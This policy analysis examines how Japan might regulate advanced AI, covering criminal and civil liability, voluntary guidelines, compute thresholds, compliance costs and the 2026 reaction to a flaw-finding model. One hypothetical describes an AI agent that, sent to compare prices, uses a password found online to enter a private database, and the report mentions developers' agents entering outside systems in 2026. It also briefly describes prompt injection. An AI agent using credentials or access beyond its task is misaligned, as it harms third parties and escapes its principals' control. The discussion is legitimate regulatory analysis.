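The Penal Code makes it a crime to write a virus for use on other people's computers without good reason, so the police can act before anyone releases it. But a company whose model helped the author would normally be guilty of assisting only if it had meant to help or had knowingly accepted the result. Japan's Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in 2011, when it upheld the acquittal of the man who wrote Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used to copy films and music illegally. The court was not satisfied that he had recognised and accepted illegal use on that scale.

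A developer that tries to keep hackers out would be even harder to convict. One that never tests its model may be just as safe from prosecution, because it does not know what the model can do. Criminal law therefore gives developers little reason to look for dangerous abilities.

The Diet passed the active cyber defence law in May 2025, and it takes effect in stages. This law does more to prevent harm. It allows the police and the armed forces to disable computers that attackers are using, and requires operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. It does not require AI companies to make their models safer.

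Japan's laws on biological and chemical weapons apply before an attack occurs. The Diet banned biological weapons in 1982, and it passed its main laws on chemical weapons in 1995, the year the religious group Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Making or possessing such weapons is itself a crime. Companies also need permission to make certain toxic chemicals, and the state restricts which laboratories may hold dangerous pathogens.

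These controls still work if a would-be attacker gets advice from an AI model, because the attacker also needs materials and equipment. They work less well if the advice is good enough to replace scarce expertise or help the attacker avoid attracting attention. The laws mainly control physical things rather than the knowledge a model supplies, and a provider that did not intend to help would probably not have broken any of them.

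In their further work, the ministries have published few details on this danger. In the July 2026 plan, published in English as the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the government promises to respond to AI-assisted crime and terrorism, including the use of biological and chemical weapons by terrorists. The only example it gives in that passage is improving the capacity to deal with cyber incidents.

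Existing law is weakest when a model does something nobody asked for. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent from Corvane, the fictional Toronto company, to compare medical supply prices. The agent finds a supplier's password online and uses it to enter a private database. The law against unauthorised access punishes people who do this deliberately, but neither the hospital nor Corvane intended it, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge.

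The supplier could sue, but it would generally have to prove that Corvane or the hospital had been careless. Japan's product liability law requires a victim to prove only a defect, but it covers physical goods and not software supplied on its own. In April 2026 the industry ministry published a guide to how existing civil law applies to AI. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, the guide distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on or that replaces the person's judgement. The guide may help courts decide who should pay, but only after the damage has happened.

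This danger became real in 2026, when AI developers' own agents entered outside systems, including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If developers cannot always control their agents, their customers are unlikely to control them better.

Japanese officials have described the danger in general terms. The July plan mentions large-scale failures caused by "chains of malfunctions", and the October founding paper of the working group on legislation refers to AI behaving unexpectedly. This wording fits the incidents but does not show that officials had them in mind. Members of the expert panel were already discussing the risks of agents in June.

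The November outline's duty to block dangerous answers would do little about such agents. The duty to report serious harm would be more useful, since officials could warn others before the same fault caused damage elsewhere.

### What the guidelines ask of developers

Guidelines can set out what developers should do before anything goes wrong, a stage that criminal law mostly doesn't cover. The government's main text under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act is the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development* (2025), which ministers adopted on 19 December 2025.

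The guideline asks companies to identify, assess and reduce the risk that people will use their AI for unlawful purposes, as the law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). It also asks them to use the latest technology to prevent inappropriate output and deal with unintended behaviour. The guideline covers all three dangers in general terms and applies to foreign companies that serve Japan. But it doesn't define "appropriateness" or set a required level of safety, so Corvane would have to decide for itself how much testing was enough.

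The guideline was written for everyone from universities to shops, and its emphasis reflects that. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's summary, the request on safety emphasises technology that identifies AI-generated material, such as watermarks, which helps against deepfakes but hardly at all against a cyberattack. The one special request the summary mentions for companies whose AI has a large influence on society concerns sharing profits with the owners of data.

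The guideline may still have some legal effect. Clifford Chance expects that following it would count in directors' favour if an AI incident raised questions about whether they had done their duty. This gives Japanese boards a reason to follow it. The guideline would matter less to the directors of an American parent company, whose duties depend mainly on American law.

The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries updated to version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, contain more specific advice for developers of advanced models. According to the ministries' overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (総務省・経済産業省, 2026), the annex for developers includes the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

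The code recommends that developers test models before release and pay attention to the gravest dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber abilities, and models that could copy themselves or train other models. It also recommends protecting model weights from theft, which the published accounts of the November outline do not mention. On paper, then, Japan's voluntary guidance covers more of the development stage than the binding duties now under discussion. But the code does not specify which test result should stop a release, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty in Japan.

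Version 1.2 also makes the guidance for the most capable models harder to find in the table of contents. A marked-up copy of the full text, 総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）* (2026), shows that the ministries renamed a section on businesses involved with "advanced AI systems". It is now named after the Hiroshima principles for everyone who works with AI, though the new heading does not necessarily mean new advice.

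The ministries added the risks of AI agents to the same version but did not settle how companies should control them. Shinnosuke Fukuoka told the expert panel in June that both the business guidelines and the industry ministry's guide on liability had put off a full treatment of agents, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府).

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden or deceptive instructions to make a model leak data or misbehave. In December 2025 a panel at the internal affairs ministry drafted security guidance against prompt injection and attempts to overload AI services. As Mynavi News reported in *AIの安全性確保へ指針案* (2026), the panel wanted developers to train language models to recognise malicious instructions and to check answers for confidential information. Companies that followed the guidance would find it easier to obtain legal protection. The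 panel accepted that no developer could eliminate the risk.

That advice would help if a criminal hijacked the hospital's agent, but not if the criminal were Corvane's own customer, because the model is supposed to follow the customer's instructions.

Some supporters of voluntary rules also see limits to them. Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University, who helped draft AI guidelines for business with the economy ministry, told Transformer that Japanese companies often follow government directions even when they are not binding. But she thought artificial general intelligence would require tougher regulation. Her point about compliance also applies mainly to Japanese companies, while foreign companies develop most of the models that would raise the gravest risks.

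### Claude Mythos and the change in 2026

The Interim Report's example of an AI-assisted cyberattack was a person using generative AI to create a virus. By July 2026 the Cabinet Office was describing agents that, without human help, find a weakness in a system, plan and carry out an attack, and revise it. One passage of the plan describes this as a possibility that worries people, but in another the government already sees the threat emerging in the discovery of unknown flaws.

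Claude Mythos, the flaw-finding model that Anthropic withheld in April, was a major cause of this change. Jiji Press reported in June that the government, with Mythos in mind, intended to work with foreign governments and AI developers.

The government first responded with better defences. On the prime minister's instructions, officials prepared a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield. Their alert of 18 May had told ministries and infrastructure operators to involve senior management, get basic security right and prepare to fix flaws faster. Under the July plan, the government would also use frontier models to search its own important systems for weaknesses and urge software companies to do the same with their products.

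Under the plan, the government would take early measures in finance and then extend them to other sectors. The plan lists the Financial Services Agency among the bodies responsible. In June the government's cybersecurity office told the expert panel that work on sharing information between the state and companies was under way in finance and other critical sectors. With such sharing, if one bank discovers a flaw in widely used software, the others can repair it before an attacker reaches them.

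None of this required a new duty on AI developers. Panel member Yosuke Okada of ABEJA, who had called for binding rules in April, said in June that the planned investment in managing risks was clearly heading in the right direction and that he saw no problem in continuing the discussion. Matsuo nevertheless announced the working group on legislation at the same meeting.

Better defences work if the defender finds a flaw first and can repair it quickly. A large bank may manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment may not, even after a warning. Japan therefore has reason to want developers to make attacks harder as well.

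Mythos also made some Japanese experts worry about access to AI. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony warned the panel that others cutting off Japan's access would be a national security risk. Ren Ito of Sakana AI thought it unfair to leave companies to work out alone which models they needed for their defence, and wanted public bodies to give them technical guidance. Both concerns are reasons to prefer the identity checks that the outline reportedly includes over a crude filter on dangerous answers, which could hamper a bank's security team more than an attacker.

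### Whether American safeguards make a Japanese duty unnecessary

Opponents of a Japanese duty can point out that large American developers already test and restrict their most dangerous models. Anthropic withheld Mythos although no Japanese rule required it to, and this protected hospitals and banks in Japan as well as elsewhere. Companies are also likely to use much the same safeguards in every country. If so, a Japanese duty to stop models from helping with cyberattacks would mostly require what these companies already do.

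Supporters of binding rules can reply that a company may change its mind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It still withheld Mythos two months later, so dropping the pledge did not mean it had abandoned caution. But the decision was Anthropic's, and the AI Promotion Act would have given Japan no power to prevent a general release.

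Foreign law provides some of the missing certainty. California's law on frontier developers has been in force since 1 January 2026, but that protection could also change. According to One Asia Lawyers Group, an American executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The order does not itself cancel any state law, but Japan has no say in whether the challenges succeed.

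The argument about American safeguards also doesn't apply to developers elsewhere. A Japanese duty would change little for a company that already blocks dangerous requests. It would matter more for a less careful provider that wanted Japanese customers, or for a careful one that later relaxed its safeguards to keep up with a competitor. It would have much less effect on open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

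## Would binding duties slow AI in Japan, and whom would they cover?

A binding law would cost Japanese developers almost nothing directly if it applied only to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other foreign companies, but the cost could matter a great deal if it applied to every Japanese company that trains a language model. The November 2026 outline does not settle which companies would be covered, because it sets no threshold for training computation or users.

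### Training computation as a threshold

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of a word. The computation this takes depends mainly on the number of tokens and on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes roughly another four per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. This gives a rule of thumb:

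training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹²). That is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union presumes a systemic risk, and just over a hundredth of the 10²⁶ in California's law.

The EU also has a much lower threshold. Ishikawa and Hattori (石川 and 服部, 2025), two lawyers at Nishimura & Asahi, explain in *EU AI法：汎用目的AIの行動規範及びガイドラインの最終版等の公表②* that the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose from 10²³ operations if it can generate language, images or video. Providers of these models must, among other things, document them and have a copyright policy. The heavier safety duties apply only to models with systemic risk.

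A company can estimate its computation from the model's structure, as in the rule of thumb, or from the chips it used. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice may be due before training ends. If a company doesn't give notice and the Commission finds out, its duties count from the day the model qualified. Under Japan's 2024 draft, officials might not have known which companies to designate, and Japan could copy the notification rule to help with this problem.

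### Which Japanese models would qualify

The worked example is close to the real case of the model PLaMo-100B, for which Preferred Elements, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Preferred Networks, published the same two figures. The table applies the rule of thumb to that model and two other large Japanese models from 2024, using the sizes their developers published.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the 10²⁵ line |
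|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | Preferred Elements | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 12% |
| LLM-jp-3 172B | National Institute of Informatics | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| Sarashina2-70B | SB Intuitions | 70 billion | 2.1 trillion | 8.8 × 10²³ | 9% |

All three exceed 10²³ but fall short of 10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ would therefore impose no new duties on these developers, while a threshold of 10²³ would cover much of the domestic industry.

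SB Intuitions has also released a model with about 460 billion parameters, but it uses only some of them for each token, and only those count in the rule of thumb. Even if it used them all, it would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations.

The first two models in the table had support from GENIAC, the government's programme for developers of generative AI. Tsuruoka (鶴岡, 2025), an industry ministry official, describes the programme in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*. GENIAC began in February 2024 and has helped companies pay for computing power in three rounds, each with about six months of support. The first round was meant to build basic skills in developing large language models, and more than 300 people gained experience in it. The second favoured efficient models and models for particular fields, and the third encouraged developers to try out their models with customers.

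This change of emphasis makes GENIAC less likely to produce a model above the European threshold. Watanabe likewise thinks Japan will struggle to compete on scale but may do well with small, capable models and models trained on good data from one field. Some of these would probably be exempt from the law in any case, since officials have considered excluding services that are low-risk by design.

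Japanese companies could still cross the European line of 10²⁵ operations. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so about 1,600 of them could reach that total in six months. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, that would cost some $17 million, which a company the size of SoftBank could easily afford. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take about 16,000 chips and $170 million, which far fewer companies would spend on one model. The models in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may already be much closer to the European line.

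### What computation misses

Training computation is attractive as a threshold because a company can estimate it before a model exists. But the law is supposed to deal with what a model can do, and the computation needed for a given ability falls as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If it halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²³ in four years, half as much as PLaMo-100B.

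DeepSeek's V3, the base of the model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is already an example of this problem. By the company's figures, V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵. A law that relied on that threshold alone would have missed V3, although one newspaper named DeepSeek among the likely targets of the November outline.

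Another difficulty arises when a company builds on somebody else's model. Suppose a Japanese company takes a foreign model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²³ of its own to improve the model's Japanese. If the law counts the total, the company has a model well above the threshold, although it did only about 1 per cent of the computation. Under the European guidelines, according to Ishikawa and Hattori, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if it adds more than a third of the original computation, which is far more than the Japanese company added.

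The one-third rule suits most businesses that adapt a model, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the adapted model is. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little further training, so a company could make a model much more dangerous while staying far below a third. Japanese officials have not yet publicly addressed this case. They have urged caution about companies that merely embed another provider's AI, but retraining a model goes further than embedding it.

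The threshold also does not count computation spent when people use the model. Many recent models solve hard problems by producing a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce a token, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10¹⁶. That is a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the model, but it may be enough to find a software flaw that the model would otherwise have missed. A provider could therefore make a service much more capable without changing the model's training computation.

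Partly for these reasons, one of the government's advisers also proposed testing models' abilities. Such tests measure what matters more directly, but a company can run them only once it has a model, and a weak result may mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The sensible arrangement is probably to use computation to decide which models need testing, and the tests to decide which need safeguards. Officials would also need the power to cover a dangerous model that falls below the computation threshold. The European Commission has this power and can consider a model's test results, training data and number of users.

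A company can also try to persuade the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. It cannot rely on its safeguards to do so, because the Commission assesses the abilities of the model itself. Japan would do well to take the same approach. Otherwise a provider could leave the law's scope by installing a filter, and nobody would check whether the filter kept working.

### What a test of Japanese users adds

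The number of users has almost opposite effects in the two systems. In the EU, the Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it, which can help bring in a model below the 10²⁵ compute threshold. Under the Japanese outline, a service has to be both capable and widely used in Japan, so the user test can only exclude services that are capable enough to be covered.

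The law would be less of a burden if duties applied only once a service had spread. A start-up with a powerful model and a few trial customers would have no duties at first, and by the time its service spread, it would have more income to pay for them. A foreign company would have less reason to withhold a new product from its first Japanese customers.

The user count needs a careful definition, though. If the law counts everyone who uses the Japanese office assistant built on the model of Corvane, the fictional Toronto company, Corvane needs figures from the software company that sells the assistant. Corvane might not learn that it had passed the limit until months later. A yearly count with a few months' notice would make this manageable.

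Under European guidance, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings its model in anyway, the Commission treats that other company as the provider. If Japan adopted this rule, Corvane could exclude Japan in its contract, and the software company would take over Corvane's duties if it ignored the exclusion. That seems fair to Corvane, but it could be a heavy burden for the software company, which knows much less about the model.

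### What the duties would cost Japanese developers

Nobody has published an estimate of what the November outline would cost. For Japanese developers, the direct cost would be close to zero with a threshold of 10²⁶, and few companies, if any, would bear it with a threshold of 10²⁵.

The cost could still affect companies thinking of building a larger model. If, for illustration, testing, reporting and legal advice cost $2 million a year, they would add more than a tenth to the cost of a $17 million training run but only about 1 per cent to that of a $170 million one. Fixed costs like these would be hardest on a newcomer whose model is just above the threshold for the rules. Some companies might keep a model slightly below the threshold to avoid them, which would be a loss if the larger model would have been useful and safe.

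The government could reduce this cost without weakening the duties. According to Tsuruoka, GENIAC pays half of a large company's eligible costs, and in later rounds it has paid two thirds for smaller companies and covered data preparation. GENIAC could also cover safety testing, and J-AISI could provide shared tests so that developers would not each have to invent their own.

SB Intuitions raised a different worry, asking the working group to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. Demands for every detail of a training method can harm even a company with plenty of staff to answer them. Limiting what officials may ask would address this worry better than raising the threshold.

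### Late or withheld releases from abroad

Japan depends heavily on foreign digital services. Tsuruoka puts the country's 2024 digital deficit, its payments abroad for such services minus its receipts, at ¥6.7 trillion. A law that delayed foreign models would therefore quickly affect Japanese companies, even those with no duties under it.

Several companies have launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. Three of the best-known cases are below.

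| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Opened in the United States and Britain in March 2023, in the EU in July | Privacy |
| Meta's AI assistant | Postponed in June 2024, launched with fewer features in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in the United States in October 2024, in the EU in spring 2025 | Competition |

These cases show that companies delay products when they face legal uncertainty, sometimes for months, but they are weak evidence about a law like the one in the Japanese outline. The disputes concerned personal data and competitors' access to Apple's system, while the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies also have an interest in blaming rules they want changed. Apple, for instance, was in open dispute with the Commission over the competition rules it blamed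 for the delay.

Google had warned against requiring approval before a launch, and the published accounts of the outline contain no such requirement. A company that already blocks dangerous requests could release its model in Japan on the same day as elsewhere. Identity checks are more likely to cause a delay, because a provider may need a way to check Japanese identity documents before it can offer its strongest hacking tools. Officials also intend to align the rules with those abroad, which would leave companies less to prepare specifically for Japan.

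A short delay can be useful. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, a few weeks may give hospitals time to repair them. Anthropic withheld Mythos for similar reasons. A delay is more worrying when it keeps an ordinary writing or programming tool off the market because a company cannot tell what the law requires. Clear rules would prevent more delays of this second kind than lenient rules would.

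### Caution among business users

Most Japanese companies use AI that others developed, and the outline would place no duties on them. They could still hesitate to use AI if they misunderstood the rules, as the government's advisers had warned. In the November draft, officials promised clearer criteria.

The 2024 draft was clearer about who was covered, because the state would have named each designated developer and any company not on the list would have known the duties did not apply to it. Under a general definition, companies have to judge for themselves, and a cautious one may pay a lawyer to confirm that it is not covered. Even without formal designation, the government could publish a list of the services it considers covered.

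Surveys and expert accounts suggest that other problems hold businesses back more. Watanabe attributes Japan's slow adoption of AI to ignorance of its advantages, worry about malfunctions and a lack of IT staff in the companies that would use it. Many Japanese companies pay outside firms to develop their software and were slow to take up cloud services and standard packages. These are partly his personal views, but they fit the internal affairs ministry's 2025 survey, in which companies' most common concern about generative AI was not knowing how to use it effectively. Other main concerns included leaks of company information and running costs.

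This is stated opinion, and people do not always know why their company has not bought something. It also covers a period when Japan had no binding rules for AI developers, so the companies had none to complain about. Still, it suggests that removing a few duties from foreign developers would do little to help a manufacturer that has nobody to set up the system.

Slow adoption may also hold back Japanese AI development. Watanabe points out that companies using AI collect data that helps improve later models, and that users can become developers. If so, training staff could help Japanese developers more than exempting them from duties that would not apply to them anyway.

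### Whether rules raise adoption by raising trust

But the government has also argued that a law which reassures people leads more of them to use AI. If so, binding duties could speed up adoption.

The four-country comparison in the Cabinet Office's summary of the bill is weak evidence for this. Japan is last in both confidence in the rules and use of generative AI, but four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and this one depends largely on Japan, the country it is supposed to explain. The correlation between people's confidence and companies' use is 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match, but it falls to 0.25 without Japan. The figures also come from separate surveys of different people, so they cannot show whether the Japanese who distrust the rules are the ones who avoid AI.

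Trends over time do little to support the argument that binding rules would increase AI use by building trust. In the internal affairs ministry's surveys, the share of Japanese individuals who had used generative AI rose from 9 per cent in the 2023 financial year to 27 per cent in 2024, before the Diet had passed any AI law. Better products and growing familiarity most likely explain the rise. Trust may have grown too, but new binding rules cannot have caused that.

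Even if some rules do raise trust in AI, the duties in the outline might not. Many people who avoid AI worry about wrong answers and their privacy, and a filter against advice on chemical weapons would address neither concern. A law on the gravest dangers might reassure people more generally by showing that someone is overseeing AI, but it might equally alarm those who had not associated chatbots with chemical weapons.

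South Korea offers a better test because its binding AI law took effect in January 2026. Researchers could compare how quickly companies in Korea and Japan adopted AI before and after that date, and ask the same companies whether the law influenced them. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the Korean fines are small and the two economies differ in other ways, but it would track companies' actual behaviour before and after a change in the law, which none of the Japanese surveys does.
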